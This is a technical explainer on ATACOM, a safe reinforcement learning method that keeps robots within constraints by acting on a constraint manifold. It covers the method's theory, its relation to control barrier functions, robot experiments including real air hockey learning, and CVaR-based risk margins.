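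2. It computes J_u and ψ from the known constraint and dynamics.
3. It computes the tangent directions B_u.
4. It evaluates the formula, sends u_s to the robot and discards u_μ.

Step 1 makes the contraction term zero in safe states, except those within the tolerance of the boundary. The 2021 version instead tracked μ over time as a separate quantity.

With several constraints, each has its own slack variable, J_k has one row per constraint, and A(μ) is diagonal. Each constraint adds one equation and one virtual control, so the policy keeps as many independent directions as the robot has controls. For a robot moving in a plane next to a straight wall, one direction moves it parallel to the wall at full speed, and the other moves it more slowly as it gets closer to the wall.

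ATACOM can also enforce equality constraints, such as keeping a tool on a tabletop. These have no slack variable, so each one reduces the dimension of the policy's action space by one. Liu and colleagues point out that this can help learning, because the agent explores a smaller space.

### How the slack function changes the action

The designer's choice of A determines how far from the boundary the robot starts to slow down. Liu and colleagues compare a linear function, A(μ) = βμ, with an exponential one, A(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1. The table gives the speed that an action of 1 produces for the robot on the line.

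| Distance μ | Linear, β = 0.3 | Linear, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 1 | Linear, β = 10 | Exponential, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Close to the boundary, exp(βμ) − 1 is almost equal to βμ, so the two functions provide the same protection there. Farther away, the exponential function restores the robot's full speed sooner. A larger β also leaves more of the safe region undisturbed, but the robot must then slow down over a shorter distance.

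Large values of β cause numerical problems too. With β = 10 and μ = 2, the exponential term is about 485 million, and J_u contains this number next to entries close to 1, so computations with the matrix lose precision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, used an earlier version of the method with a different slack formula, SoftCorner, which also leaves actions almost unchanged far from the boundary.

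The formula slows motion away from a boundary as much as motion towards it. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why the tangent directions must vary smoothly

The tangent space has many possible bases, and the policy's action is a list of coordinates in whichever basis the program computes. On the line, (μ, −1) and (−μ, 1) both point along the manifold, but in opposite directions. If the program used the first at one step and the second at the next, the same action would move the robot forwards and then backwards, and the policy could not learn from actions whose effects changed in this way.

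Standard numerical methods cause such flips. Liu and colleagues trace them to a sign function in the usual matrix decompositions, which can reverse a direction when an entry passes through zero. They also found an ambiguity in the 2021 version, which used the equation k + ½μ² = 0. When k = −2, for example, μ can be 2 or −2, and the tangent directions at these two points move the robot in opposite ways. The policy does not observe μ, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The newer slack variables remove this ambiguity because each safe state has exactly one value of μ.

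The 2025 version fixes the basis by computing any set of perpendicular unit tangent vectors, then rotating or reflecting them to bring them as close as possible to the robot's original controls. On the line, this always selects (μ, −1), so a positive action always means forwards. With a seven-joint arm far from all boundaries, the first component of the action mainly moves the first joint.

For some equality constraints, no basis of the tangent space varies smoothly over the whole constraint manifold. If a tool has to stay on the surface of a sphere, for example, the hairy ball theorem rules out such a basis, because every smooth tangent vector field on a sphere is zero somewhere. Liu and colleagues leave this case open.

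### The safety theorem

The theorem in the 2025 paper requires three main conditions:

- The constraint function is differentiable, and at least one state is safe.
- At every boundary point, the robot's controls can influence all active constraints independently. A constraint is active if k = 0.
- The control equation ψ + J_u(u_s, u_μ) = 0 has a solution within the limits of the robot's motors, throughout the region that the theorem covers.

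Under these conditions, a system that starts on the manifold stays on it, and one that starts close enough converges to it.

The second condition implies that there are never more active constraints than controls, but it also requires that the controls can influence each active constraint separately. A robot with two velocity controls satisfies this requirement when it touches two walls that meet in a corner, because it can change its distance to each wall separately. If it fits exactly between two parallel walls, it still has two active constraints and two controls, but it fails the requirement because moving away from one wall moves it towards the other.

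The proof follows the error e = k + μ, which is zero on the manifold. Its rate of change is ė = ψ + J_u(u_s, u_μ). After substituting the controller, the drift compensation cancels ψ because the equation is solvable, and the tangential term contributes nothing because J_u B_u = 0. The contraction term remains. When the controls can influence all constraints independently, this leaves

ė = −Ke, so e(t) = e(0) · exp(−Kt).

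If the error starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever action the policy chooses. The state then satisfies k = −μ, and since μ is never negative, k ≤ 0.

The full proof measures distance from the manifold with V = ½eᵀe and shows that V never increases. It must exclude singular points, which are unsafe states where the contraction term has no effect. For example, an obstacle between s = −1 and s = 1 gives the constraint k(s) = 1 − s² ≤ 0. At the centre of the obstacle, the derivative of k is zero, so the contraction term has no direction in which to push the robot out. The error there is 1, and the theorem covers only starting points with a smaller error.

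A reinforcement learning policy draws a new action at random at every step, while the basic theorem assumes a controller that changes smoothly. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem by treating each new action as a switch to a different system. These systems share the measure V, so convergence still holds if there is a minimum time between switches. The proof assumes that the policy's action stays fixed between switches while the controller updates u_s continuously, but a digital controller holds both fixed during each step.

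The condition on motor limits is the hardest to check. If a solution requires a force that the motors can't deliver, the robot leaves the manifold even though the formula is correct. Liu and colleagues state that only careful design of the constraints can satisfy this condition, and finding constraints that account for the motors remains, in their view, an open problem.

### Bounded disturbances

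A second theorem covers errors in the model and outside disturbances. Suppose the true motion is

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u_s + ε,

where the size of ε never exceeds ω. If the length of the gradient J_k is at most j, the disturbance can increase the error at a rate of at most jω, while the contraction term reduces it at a rate of K times its size. The error therefore shrinks whenever it is larger than

jω/K.

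Because μ cannot be negative, a violation k cannot exceed the error k + μ, so the long-run limit on the error also applies to violations. With a disturbance of up to 0.05 m/s, a gradient of length 1 and a gain of 10, this limit is 5 mm. The designer could prevent these remaining violations by requiring the robot to stay 5 mm farther away.

Doubling the gain halves the limit, but it also doubles the speed that the contraction term requires for a given error, and the motors must be able to reach that speed. The theorem also requires a hard bound on the disturbance. Gaussian noise has no such bound, because arbitrarily large values are possible, though very rare.

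### Robots controlled by acceleration

The controller does not work for a limit on position if the robot's motors set its acceleration. Consider again a car that drives towards a wall. Its state consists of its position and speed, and the control is its acceleration. The constraint depends only on position, and acceleration has no immediate effect on position, so J_k G is zero. The row J_u becomes [0, A(μ)], and the formula gives

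u_s = u and u_μ = −v/A(μ),

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the wall. The controller thus passes the policy's acceleration through unchanged and lets the slack absorb the entire motion. Near the wall, A(μ) goes to zero and u_μ grows without limit, so the argument that μ never runs out no longer applies. The car hits the wall without the controller ever having braked.

In control theory, the number of times one has to differentiate a constraint before the control appears is its relative degree, as *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines it. A position limit has relative degree 1 for a robot with velocity control and 2 for one with acceleration control. Liu and colleagues handle the second case by replacing the constraint with

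k*(s, ṡ) = ζ(k(s)) + k̇(s) ≤ 0,

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. The new constraint includes the speed, so acceleration affects it immediately, and the rest of the construction works as before. If k is minus the distance d and ζ is multiplication by a number z, the constraint becomes v ≤ zd. The closer the wall, the more slowly the car may approach it, and at the wall its approach speed must be zero.

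The brakes limit how large z can be. A car moving at the limit v = zd has to decelerate at zv. With brakes of 5 m/s² and a top speed of 10 m/s, z can be at most 0.5. The car then starts to brake 20 m from the wall, although it could stop in 10 m. With z = 2, it could come within 5 m of the wall at 10 m/s, where it would need a deceleration of 20 m/s², and it would crash.

The exact stopping condition, d ≥ v²/(2b), corresponds to the limit v ≤ √(2bd), where b is the braking deceleration. This limit lets the car get closer at high speed, but the square root is infinitely steep at d = 0, so the new constraint would not be differentiable there. The linear rule avoids this problem but is more conservative.

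The rewritten constraint protects the robot only if it starts with both k ≤ 0 and k* ≤ 0. With z = 0.5, the earlier example of a car 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s meets only the first condition. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the general technique also guarantees safety only in states that meet both conditions.

### The link to control barrier functions

The idea for k* comes from research on control barrier functions (CBFs), and ATACOM itself is closely related to them. A CBF h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the controller has to satisfy

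ḣ ≥ −R(h),

where R is an increasing function with R(0) = 0, so the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. According to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), most designers choose a linear R.

Nagumo's theorem, an older result, restricts ḣ only at the boundary of the safe set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) extended the condition to the whole set. Earlier methods often required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which never lets the system move closer to the boundary. The condition with R allows this and still guarantees safety. Under mild assumptions it is also necessary, so any set that some controller can keep safe satisfies it.

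ATACOM satisfies a condition of this type. Let h = −k, which equals μ on the manifold. Then

ḣ = μ̇ = A(μ)u_μ ≥ −mA(h),

where −m is again the lowest value of the virtual control. This is the CBF condition with R = mA, so the slack function has the same role as R. The contraction term also has a counterpart. Outside the safe set, h and R(h) are negative, so the CBF condition forces h to rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, note that this brings the system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

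Like Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, a CBF filter replaces the policy's action u with the closest permitted command, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. ATACOM rescales the action instead. For the robot on the line with R(h) = h, the filter requires u_s ≤ μ, so it sends the smaller of u and μ. The table compares the robot's speeds under the two methods for an action of 1.

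| Distance μ | CBF filter, R(h) = h | ATACOM, A(μ) = μ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The filter changes the action only within 1 unit of the boundary, where it slows the robot so that its speed is proportional to its distance from the boundary, while ATACOM changes the action slightly at every distance.

This contradicts an explanation in the 2025 paper. Liu and colleagues write that ATACOM did better in a quadrotor experiment because it adjusts actions near the boundary, whereas the CBF filter modifies an action only after a violation. But a CBF filter intervenes when the proposed action would violate ḣ ≥ −R(h), which can happen well inside the safe set. In the example, it happens at any distance below 1, while k is still negative.

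Their general discussion of CBFs also describes a typical filter as requiring that k not increase, which leaves out R(h). That rule would stop the robot from moving closer to the boundary at any distance if it applied everywhere. If it applied only after the robot had crossed the boundary, it would match their explanation but would not be the CBF condition.

A filter with a very steep R can come close to the described behaviour. With R(h) = 100h, a robot moving at 1 m/s slows down only in the last centimetre. At 50 control steps per second it travels 2 cm per step, so it may cross the boundary before the filter changes its action. The slope of R therefore matters as much for a CBF filter as β does for ATACOM, and a fair comparison requires tuning both.

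Liu and colleagues also note that ATACOM needs only matrix operations and that its output is an explicit function of the action, which makes it easy to compute gradients through it. Easy gradients help when the agent learns the constraint and the policy together, as in a later extension. But Ames and colleagues show that the filter also has an explicit formula when there is a single constraint and no motor limits, so ATACOM's advantage applies mainly to problems with several constraints.

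ATACOM's other advantage is that when no command satisfies all the constraints, its pseudo-inverse still returns the command that comes closest to solving the control equation, whereas the quadratic program has no solution. That command is not necessarily safe, and a CBF filter with soft constraints, like those in Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' safety layer, would also return a command.

### Tests with static obstacles and a quadrotor

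In the simplest test in the 2025 paper, a robot moving in a plane must reach a target without hitting a round obstacle or leaving the area. The policy controls the robot's velocity at 100 Hz and learns with SAC for a million steps. Liu and colleagues tested linear and exponential slack functions with β = 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, running training 25 times for each of the eight settings. The robot did not hit the obstacle in any of these runs, even though every policy started untrained.

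The settings affected only how well the robot did its task. Larger values of β and the exponential function gave better rewards. With a linear function and β = 0.3, the robot failed to reach the target in time. This may be because, by the speeds calculated above, an action at this setting has only about half its normal effect 2 units from a boundary and less than a third at 1 unit.

In the quadrotor test, a simulated Crazyflie had to follow a target along a figure of eight between walls. The state has 13 dimensions and the control has four. The height constraint combines position and vertical speed, as in the rewritten constraint for acceleration control. A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, so the horizontal constraints limit its tilt according to its distance from the walls. Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with CBF filters based on two solvers, with and without random disturbances.

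ATACOM had a higher share of safe episodes over all of training, and disturbances affected it less. The disturbances were Gaussian, so the theorem for bounded disturbances does not strictly cover this test. The timing of the filter does not explain the difference, and the cause remains unclear. It could be ATACOM's gradual slowing, which leaves more room for errors, or the choice of R. The faster computation saved only about seven minutes in a five-hour training run, because the learning algorithm takes up most of the time.

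In earlier experiments on simulated air hockey with a three-joint arm, Liu and colleagues found that ATACOM earned more reward and had smaller violations than Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Much of this advantage came from ATACOM's prior knowledge of the constraints. The safety layer had to learn them from data and did not learn the joint speed limits properly.

The 2022 experiments removed this difference by giving the safety layer the same constraint functions as ATACOM. A simulated arm had to reach targets above a table or inside a shelf, with 34 constraints on collisions and joint positions. ATACOM with SAC again did better than the safety layer, over 25 runs per method. Liu and colleagues also replaced the learned policy with a simple rule that always heads for the target. The arm then often got stuck at joint limits or behind parts of the shelf, because ATACOM can block dangerous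 motions but relies on a learned policy to find a way around obstacles.

### Limits of discrete time

The proofs assume that the controller reacts continuously, but a real controller updates its command at fixed intervals. Liu and colleagues ran the planar robot at 100 Hz and a simulated air hockey arm at 50 Hz, and they list the need for a high control frequency as a limitation. Even with an accurate model of the air hockey arm, 0.1% of its training episodes contained violations. They attribute these violations mainly to the low control frequency and to small errors in following the commanded motion.

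The slack function is one source of error. Near the boundary, a robot on the line with a linear slack function and an action of 1 moves about βμ · Δt in a step of length Δt. If β · Δt is greater than 1, this can exceed μ, the robot's distance to the boundary, so the robot crosses it in a single step. At 100 Hz, this would take a β above 100, but for a robot that moves ten times as fast, the threshold would be 10.

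Curved boundaries cause errors at any β. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s along the inside of a circular fence with a radius of 1 m. At 50 Hz, it takes straight 2 cm steps along the tangent, and each step moves it 0.2 mm outward. With a gain of 10, the contraction term removes a fifth of the violation per step, so the violation settles at about 1 mm. At 100 Hz, it would settle at about 0.5 mm.

Raising the gain reduces this violation only up to a point. If K · Δt exceeds 1, the correction overshoots, and if it exceeds 2, each correction increases the error. Liu and colleagues saw the effect of long steps in simulations of a KUKA arm playing air hockey. The policy chose a new action 50 times per second, but the controller recalculated the motor torques at every simulation step. With steps of 1, 2 or 4 milliseconds, the arm learned to hit the puck, and shorter steps led to smaller violations.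 With steps of 20 milliseconds, the corrections dominated the policy's actions, and the arm learned poorly.

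## ATACOM with partial knowledge: moving obstacles and a real air hockey robot

The ATACOM controller needs a model of everything that affects its constraints. A designer can usually model the robot, whose dimensions and joint limits are known, but not a person walking past it. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the method to cases where the designer knows only how the robot moves.

This version of ATACOM splits the state into two parts. The controllable state q describes the robot, for example by its joint angles, and has known control-affine dynamics, q̇ = f(q) + G(q)u_q. The uncontrollable state z describes whatever else matters for safety, such as a person's position. The controller has no model of how z will change and observes only its current value and velocity ż.

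The constraint depends on both parts, k(q, z) ≤ 0. By the chain rule, k changes at the rate

J_q(f + Gu_q) + J_z ż,

where J_q and J_z are the derivatives of k with respect to q and z. The term J_z ż changes k whatever the robot does, just as a wind would, so it becomes part of the drift:

ψ = J_q f + J_z ż.

The rest of the controller stays the same, with J_u = [J_q G, A(μ)].

Suppose a robot at position q on a line faces an obstacle at z, and the constraint is k = q − z ≤ 0, so the slack μ is the gap between them. The obstacle approaches at 0.5 m/s, which makes ψ = 0.5. With A(μ) = μ and an action of 1, which means full speed ahead, the robot's velocity is

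q̇ = −0.5/(1 + μ²) + μ/√(1 + μ²).

The robot drives forwards at 0.79 m/s when the gap is 2 m and backs away at 0.40 m/s when the gap is 0.1 m. At the boundary, it retreats as fast as the obstacle advances.

If the controller treated the obstacle as stationary, the robot would still move slowly forwards when it was 0.1 m from the boundary, and it would reach the boundary within 0.2 seconds. The contraction term would push it back only after that. With a gain of 10, the violation would settle at 5 cm, the limit that the disturbance theorem gives for an unmodelled speed of 0.5 m/s.

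### Why the controller clips the drift

When the obstacle moves away at 0.5 m/s, ψ is −0.5. The compensation term then has the opposite sign and adds 0.5/(1 + μ²) to the robot's velocity, or 0.25 m/s at a gap of 1 m. This makes the robot follow the obstacle, because the formula cancels any change in k, even one that makes the robot safer. Drift clipping prevents this by setting negative values of ψ to zero, separately for each constraint.

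Liu and colleagues show the effect with a robot that receives the same action at every step while an obstacle crosses its path diagonally. The robot swerved as the obstacle approached, both with and without clipping. With clipping, it soon returned to its original direction after the obstacle had passed, instead of following the obstacle as it did without clipping.

### A robot among moving obstacles

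They then tested how much the quality of the velocity measurement matters. A robot moving in two dimensions had to reach a target among 2, 6 or 10 obstacles, whose top speed was 50%, 100% or 150% of the robot's own. The obstacles either circled their starting points or moved randomly. A simple rule, not a learned policy, always proposed heading straight for the target, and ATACOM converted this proposal into a command.

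The controller received exact obstacle velocities, estimated velocities or no velocities. Without velocities, it treated every obstacle as stationary at each step. The estimates came from changes in the obstacles' positions, to which Liu and colleagues had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The table gives the share of successful episodes, out of 1,000 per setting, for obstacles on circular paths. An episode succeeded if the robot reached the target in time without a collision.

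| Obstacle speed | Number of obstacles | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | No velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 150% | 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 150% | 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Estimated velocities worked almost as well as exact ones when the obstacles were few or slow, but much worse when there were many fast ones. Computing a velocity from two positions amplifies the noise in them. If the positions are one control step apart (0.01 seconds at 100 Hz), noise of 0.03 in each leads to a typical velocity error of about 4 units per second. Averaging over more steps would reduce this error, but the estimate would lag when an obstacle turned.

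Random motion was easier for the robot than circular paths. With 10 fast obstacles, the success rates were 0.96, 0.80 and 0.46.

Some failures occurred even with exact obstacle velocities, because in a crowd the motors cannot always deliver the command that the safety theorem requires. An obstacle that keeps following the robot at 1.5 m/s will close a 1 m gap in two seconds, even if the robot flees at its top speed of 1 m/s. With obstacles only as fast as the robot, the failures occurred when there were 10 of them and several closed in at once, leaving no action that could avoid them all.

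The constraint in this test depends only on the robot's current distance to each obstacle, so nothing stops the robot from entering a gap that is about to close. Liu and colleagues suggest designing the constraint with reachability analysis, which computes the states from which the robot can still escape. They also suggest that a policy trained with a limit on cumulative cost could learn to avoid such traps, which the rule in this test could not learn to do.

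### Constraints from learned distance functions

A circle is a good enough description of an obstacle in a plane, but no simple formula gives the distance between a robot arm and a person or a shelf. The 2022 experiments with ATACOM used a neural network for this. It learns a signed distance function, which takes a point in space and returns the distance to the nearest surface, with a negative sign for points inside the object. If d is this distance for a point on the arm, the constraint is

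k = d_min − d ≤ 0,

where d_min is the required clearance. For a person, the distance also depends on posture, which belongs to the uncontrollable state z. The network is differentiable, so the controller can compute J_q from the gradient of d and the known geometry of the arm.

Liu and colleagues describe several of those experiments, all with TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. Using learned distance functions, TIAGo reached for targets inside a shelf in one task and, in another, held a cup upright while avoiding a person in a shared workspace. In a navigation task, it drove to a target among other mobile robots that did not react to it. The known part of the model for this task was a unicycle, which can drive forwards and turn but not move sideways. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, then ran some of them on a real robot without further learning.

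With a learned distance function, the safety theorem applies to the shape the network represents. If the network places a person's elbow 3 cm too far away, the robot may come 3 cm closer than the designer intended. The designer can increase d_min to allow for this, but needs to know how large the errors can be.

A simpler approach is to enclose each object in a box. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, did this for a robot arm controlled by π0, a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. An image-segmentation model and depth cameras located the objects in three dimensions, but for the tests the researchers drew the boxes by hand to make sure they were reliable. A set of virtual spheres covered the arm, and ATACOM kept them outside the boxes and above the table. π0 chose actions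 15 times per second, and ATACOM updated the commands 60 times per second.

With ATACOM, the arm violated no constraints on three tasks that involved putting objects in a box. Without it, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, even though π0 had been fine-tuned on safe demonstrations. ATACOM increased the average time for a successful attempt only from 23 to 25 seconds. It lowered the success rate on the hardest task but raised it on the easiest, where avoiding the table led to better grasps. The main limitation is that the arm avoids only objects that have a bounding box.

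### When the speed limit is wrong

The designer's model of the robot can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues studied one such error in simulated air hockey, where a seven-joint KUKA arm holds a mallet and has to hit a puck into the opponent's goal. They set the maximum joint speed in ATACOM's model to 50%, 80%, 90%, 100%, 110%, 120% or 150% of the true maximum. For each setting, they did five training runs of three million steps with SAC.

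Assuming too low a limit was generally safe because the arm could carry out every command, but the shots were slower and scored less often. Assuming too high a limit improved performance but caused more violations, because ATACOM sometimes commanded speeds that the joints could not reach, and the tracking controller cut them to the true limit.

Cutting a command in this way can be dangerous because it changes the direction of the motion as well as its speed. Suppose the mallet's height changes at the rate v₁ − 3v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of two joints. The command (1.5, 0.5) would keep the height constant. If neither joint can exceed a speed of 1, the arm carries out (1, 0.5) instead, and the mallet moves down into the table at a rate of 0.5. Scaling both speeds by the same factor would have kept the mallet at the same height.

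The correct limit gave the 0.1% violation rate already mentioned. A designer who is unsure of the limit should therefore guess low and accept slower shots. Other errors are unsafe in either direction. If the model has the wrong length for an arm link, for example, the mallet may end up too high in one posture and too low in another.

### Learning on the real robot

The same task on a real table was the first test of whether ATACOM could keep a real robot safe during learning. Earlier work had run only fully trained policies on real robots.

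The arm had to satisfy 21 constraints. Fourteen were the upper and lower limits of the seven joint angles. Five kept the mallet within the edges of the table and close to the right height, and two kept the wrist and elbow clear of the table. All of these depend only on the arm's joint angles, not on the puck, so the agent could be wrong about the puck's motion and miss a shot without endangering the robot.

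Liu and colleagues first trained the policy and its critic in simulation until they stopped improving. Training from scratch on the real robot would have taken more than 100 hours. The policy scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but on 12% on the real table. It still hit the puck hard, but scoring requires a precise angle, and both the arm's tracking errors and the puck's movements differed from those in the simulator.

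Training then continued on the robot as follows:

1. The pre-trained policy played 100 episodes to collect real data.
2. The critic trained on these data while the policy stayed fixed. Its estimates from the simulator were so inaccurate on the real table that using them immediately would have ruined the policy.
3. SAC resumed training of both networks for 3,000 episodes. The updates took place between episodes, because the computer was too busy to make them during play. A loss function that gives less weight to very large errors limited the effect of faulty measurements.

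This took about 24 hours, or 29 seconds per episode, including the time a second robot needed to put the puck back. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on 100 shots every 500 episodes. After 500 episodes, it was worse than at the start, because the critic was still adapting to the real table. After 3,000, it scored on 71% of its shots, compared with 30% for the planning baseline, which computes each shot from a model without learning.

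The agent had learned to allow for the table's uneven airflow, which made the puck drift more on the right side. The planner did not adapt to this drift and did worse on that side, but it hit the puck faster, at 1.23 m/s compared with the agent's 0.97 m/s.

The largest violation in the evaluation shots was close to zero, which is good evidence that the policies were safe at each stage of learning. But this figure does not cover the thousands of training episodes between evaluations, in which the agent explored more. All the results come from one training run.

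### Planning as a way across the gap

Combining learning with planning can also close the gap between simulation and reality. Jankowski, Marić and colleagues (2024) did this in *Distilling Contact Planning for Fast Trajectory Optimization in Robot Air Hockey* and reached a similar success rate without any training on the real table. A neural network chooses the angle at which to hit the puck. It learned this from examples that a slow optimiser had solved in advance, using a model of the puck based on 100 seconds of simulated play. Model predictive control then brings the mallet to the chosen point while respecting the constraints. It plans a short movement, carries out the first step and plans again, repeating this 50 times per second.

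They compared three versions of their method with the planning baseline and an ATACOM policy trained only in simulation, using 100 shots each. The table shows the share of shots that scored in their tests and in those of Liu and colleagues. The last row shows the version that prioritizes accuracy.

| Method | Liu: simulation | Liu: real robot | Jankowski: simulation | Jankowski: real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
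| ATACOM, trained only in simulation | 87% | 12% | 90% | 13% |
| ATACOM, after training on the robot | – | 71% | – | – |
| Planning baseline | – | 30% | 51% | 49% |
| Learned shot angle with predictive control | – | – | 93% | 78% |

Without further training, the ATACOM policy transferred almost equally badly in the two studies. The planning baseline, however, scored with 49% of its shots in the test of Jankowski and colleagues and 30% in the other study, so their test may have been easier. With 100 shots per test, the difference between 71% and 78% could also be chance. Their method has a clearer advantage in speed, since its successful shots crossed the goal line at 1.72 m/s on average, compared with 0.66 m/s for the ATACOM policy. A more aggressive version reached 2.37 m/s but scored with only 31% of its shots.

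### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS 2023 compared a wider range of approaches. Teams developed their players in an ideal simulator, and the organisers, who included ATACOM's developers, tested them in a modified one. There the arm behaved slightly differently, observations were noisy, the air disturbed the puck, and the tracking system sometimes failed to detect the puck. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

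In the qualifying stage, each player played 1,000 episodes each of hitting, defending and repositioning the puck. A player received three penalty points for an episode if the mallet left its permitted area, two if a joint exceeded its angle limit and one if a joint moved too fast. Slow computation also added penalty points. The table shows selected entries, with the penalty points from each player's worst task.

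| Player | Main approach | Score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Planning and predictive control, with some learned parts | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Separate PPO policies, selected by hand-written rules | 66.2 | 341.0 |
| RL3_polimi | SAC with ATACOM for defence, tuned rules for the other tasks | 41.0 | 920.0 |
| SpaceR | One policy for the whole game, trained with a learned model of the game | 34.4 | 221.0 |
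| Organisers' baseline | Planning | 28.5 | 352.5 |
| Organisers' baseline | Reinforcement learning with ATACOM | 27.8 | 33.0 |

AiRLIHockey, whose team included Jankowski and Marić, used an early form of the method described above. It also won all 11 of its matches in the tournament that followed, scoring 270 goals and conceding 8. Its learned parts mainly predicted the puck's motion and chose how to hit it, while a planner moved the arm.

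The ATACOM baseline had about a tenth of the winner's penalty points but scored much less. RL3_polimi's results show the effect of ATACOM within a single team. Its defence skill, which used ATACOM, stopped the puck in 61.6% of episodes and collected 1.5 penalty points, while its rules for hitting, which did not use ATACOM, collected 920. The team first tried ATACOM's velocity-control version, which kept breaking the joint speed limits. It succeeded with the acceleration-control version after restricting the accelerations the policy could choose.

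Many entries penalised constraint violations in the reward. Liu and colleagues found that this could work in situations like those in training but fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Teams complied better with the constraints if they built more knowledge of the arm into their players, for instance by calculating which joint movements would keep the mallet at table height. The organisers conclude that entries combining learning with prior knowledge did better than those that relied on data alone. They acknowledge that there were few entries, and experience with robots may explain part of the difference.

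They also switched on the simulator's changes one at a time. Errors in the model of the arm had little effect, because the controller that tracks the commands corrected for them. Disturbances to the puck, which the teams could only observe and not model, and gaps in its tracking caused the most trouble.

Finally, the organisers ran the top three players on real robots, where all of them did considerably worse than in simulation. Measuring, computing and moving took about 40 milliseconds, a delay the simulator did not include. A mallet at 1 m/s travels 4 cm in that time, so a movement that was safe in simulation could make the mallet hit the edge of the table. The organisers added a safety layer that checked each command before the robot executed it. They could not let the players train on the real robots, because the equipment was scarce and needed constant supervision. The challenge therefore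 measured only how well already trained players transfer to real robots.

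## Risk margins on known constraints

ATACOM's theorem on disturbances does not cover Gaussian sensor noise, and a person's next move in a crowd is uncertain. If the designer knows the constraint function k but has only probabilities for its next value, CVaR can turn those probabilities into a safety margin. WCSAC applies CVaR to a discounted sum of costs, while the methods below apply it to a single step and require the average of k over its worst outcomes to be at most zero.

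### How much clearance CVaR requires

Suppose a robot plans to stop at a distance d from a wall, and its actual distance differs from d by a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 cm. The constraint value is minus the actual distance. Its CVaR at level 0.95 is −d + 2.06 × 2 cm, so keeping the CVaR at or below 0 requires a planned distance of at least 4.1 cm. The same limit on VaR would require only 1.64 × 2 = 3.3 cm.

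The limit on CVaR also limits the probability of a violation. VaR marks the start of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so the average of that share cannot be lower than VaR. If CVaR(k) ≤ 0, then VaR(k) ≤ 0 too. By definition, k stays at or below its VaR with probability at least α, and therefore

P(k > 0) ≤ 1 − α.

Keeping the violation probability below 5% does not guarantee that the CVaR constraint holds. Suppose k is −1 cm with probability 98% and 10 cm with probability 2%. The violation probability is 2%, below the 5% limit, but the worst 5% of outcomes average (2 × 10 − 3 × 1)/5 = 3.4 cm. The CVaR constraint fails here because CVaR also depends on how deep the violation is.

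For Gaussian noise, the violation probability under a CVaR limit is well below 1 − α. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this probability. The last column of this table applies the formula to an error of 2 cm.

| Level α | Clearance for VaR | Clearance for CVaR | Violation probability with the CVaR clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 cm | 1.6 cm | 21% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 cm | 3.5 cm | 4.0% |
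| 0.95 | 3.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 4.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 0.4% |

### ROSCOM: margins on the constraint manifold

*ROSCOM* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds such margins to ATACOM. In one of its examples, an air hockey robot's sensors give a noisy estimate of the table's height, so the mallet may hit the table if the controller treats every estimate as exact.

ROSCOM replaces k with k + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with a known mean and standard deviation σ, independent for each constraint. If the mean is zero, the probability that k + ε ≤ 0 is Φ(−k/σ). Requiring this to be at least α gives the VaR bound

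k ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(α),

and requiring the CVaR of k + ε to be at most zero gives

k ≤ −σφ(Φ⁻¹(α))/(1 − α).

Either bound adds a margin m to the constraint k, so the constraint manifold becomes k + m + ½μ² = 0, where ½μ² is the slack term from the 2021 version of ATACOM. The policy still chooses among tangent directions, and the robot slows down as if the boundary were closer by m.

Equality constraints, such as staying on a circle, are harder because continuous noise makes exact equality impossible. Gu and colleagues divide the permitted risk equally between the two sides. With f for the signed distance from the circle and α = 0.99, their VaR bounds are f < −2.58σ and f > 2.58σ, and no state satisfies both. Between these two values, noise makes it uncertain which side of the circle the robot is on. A usable requirement needs a tolerance, such as staying within 5 cm of the circle with probability 99%.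 Gu and colleagues include one in their problem statement but set it to zero in the derivation.

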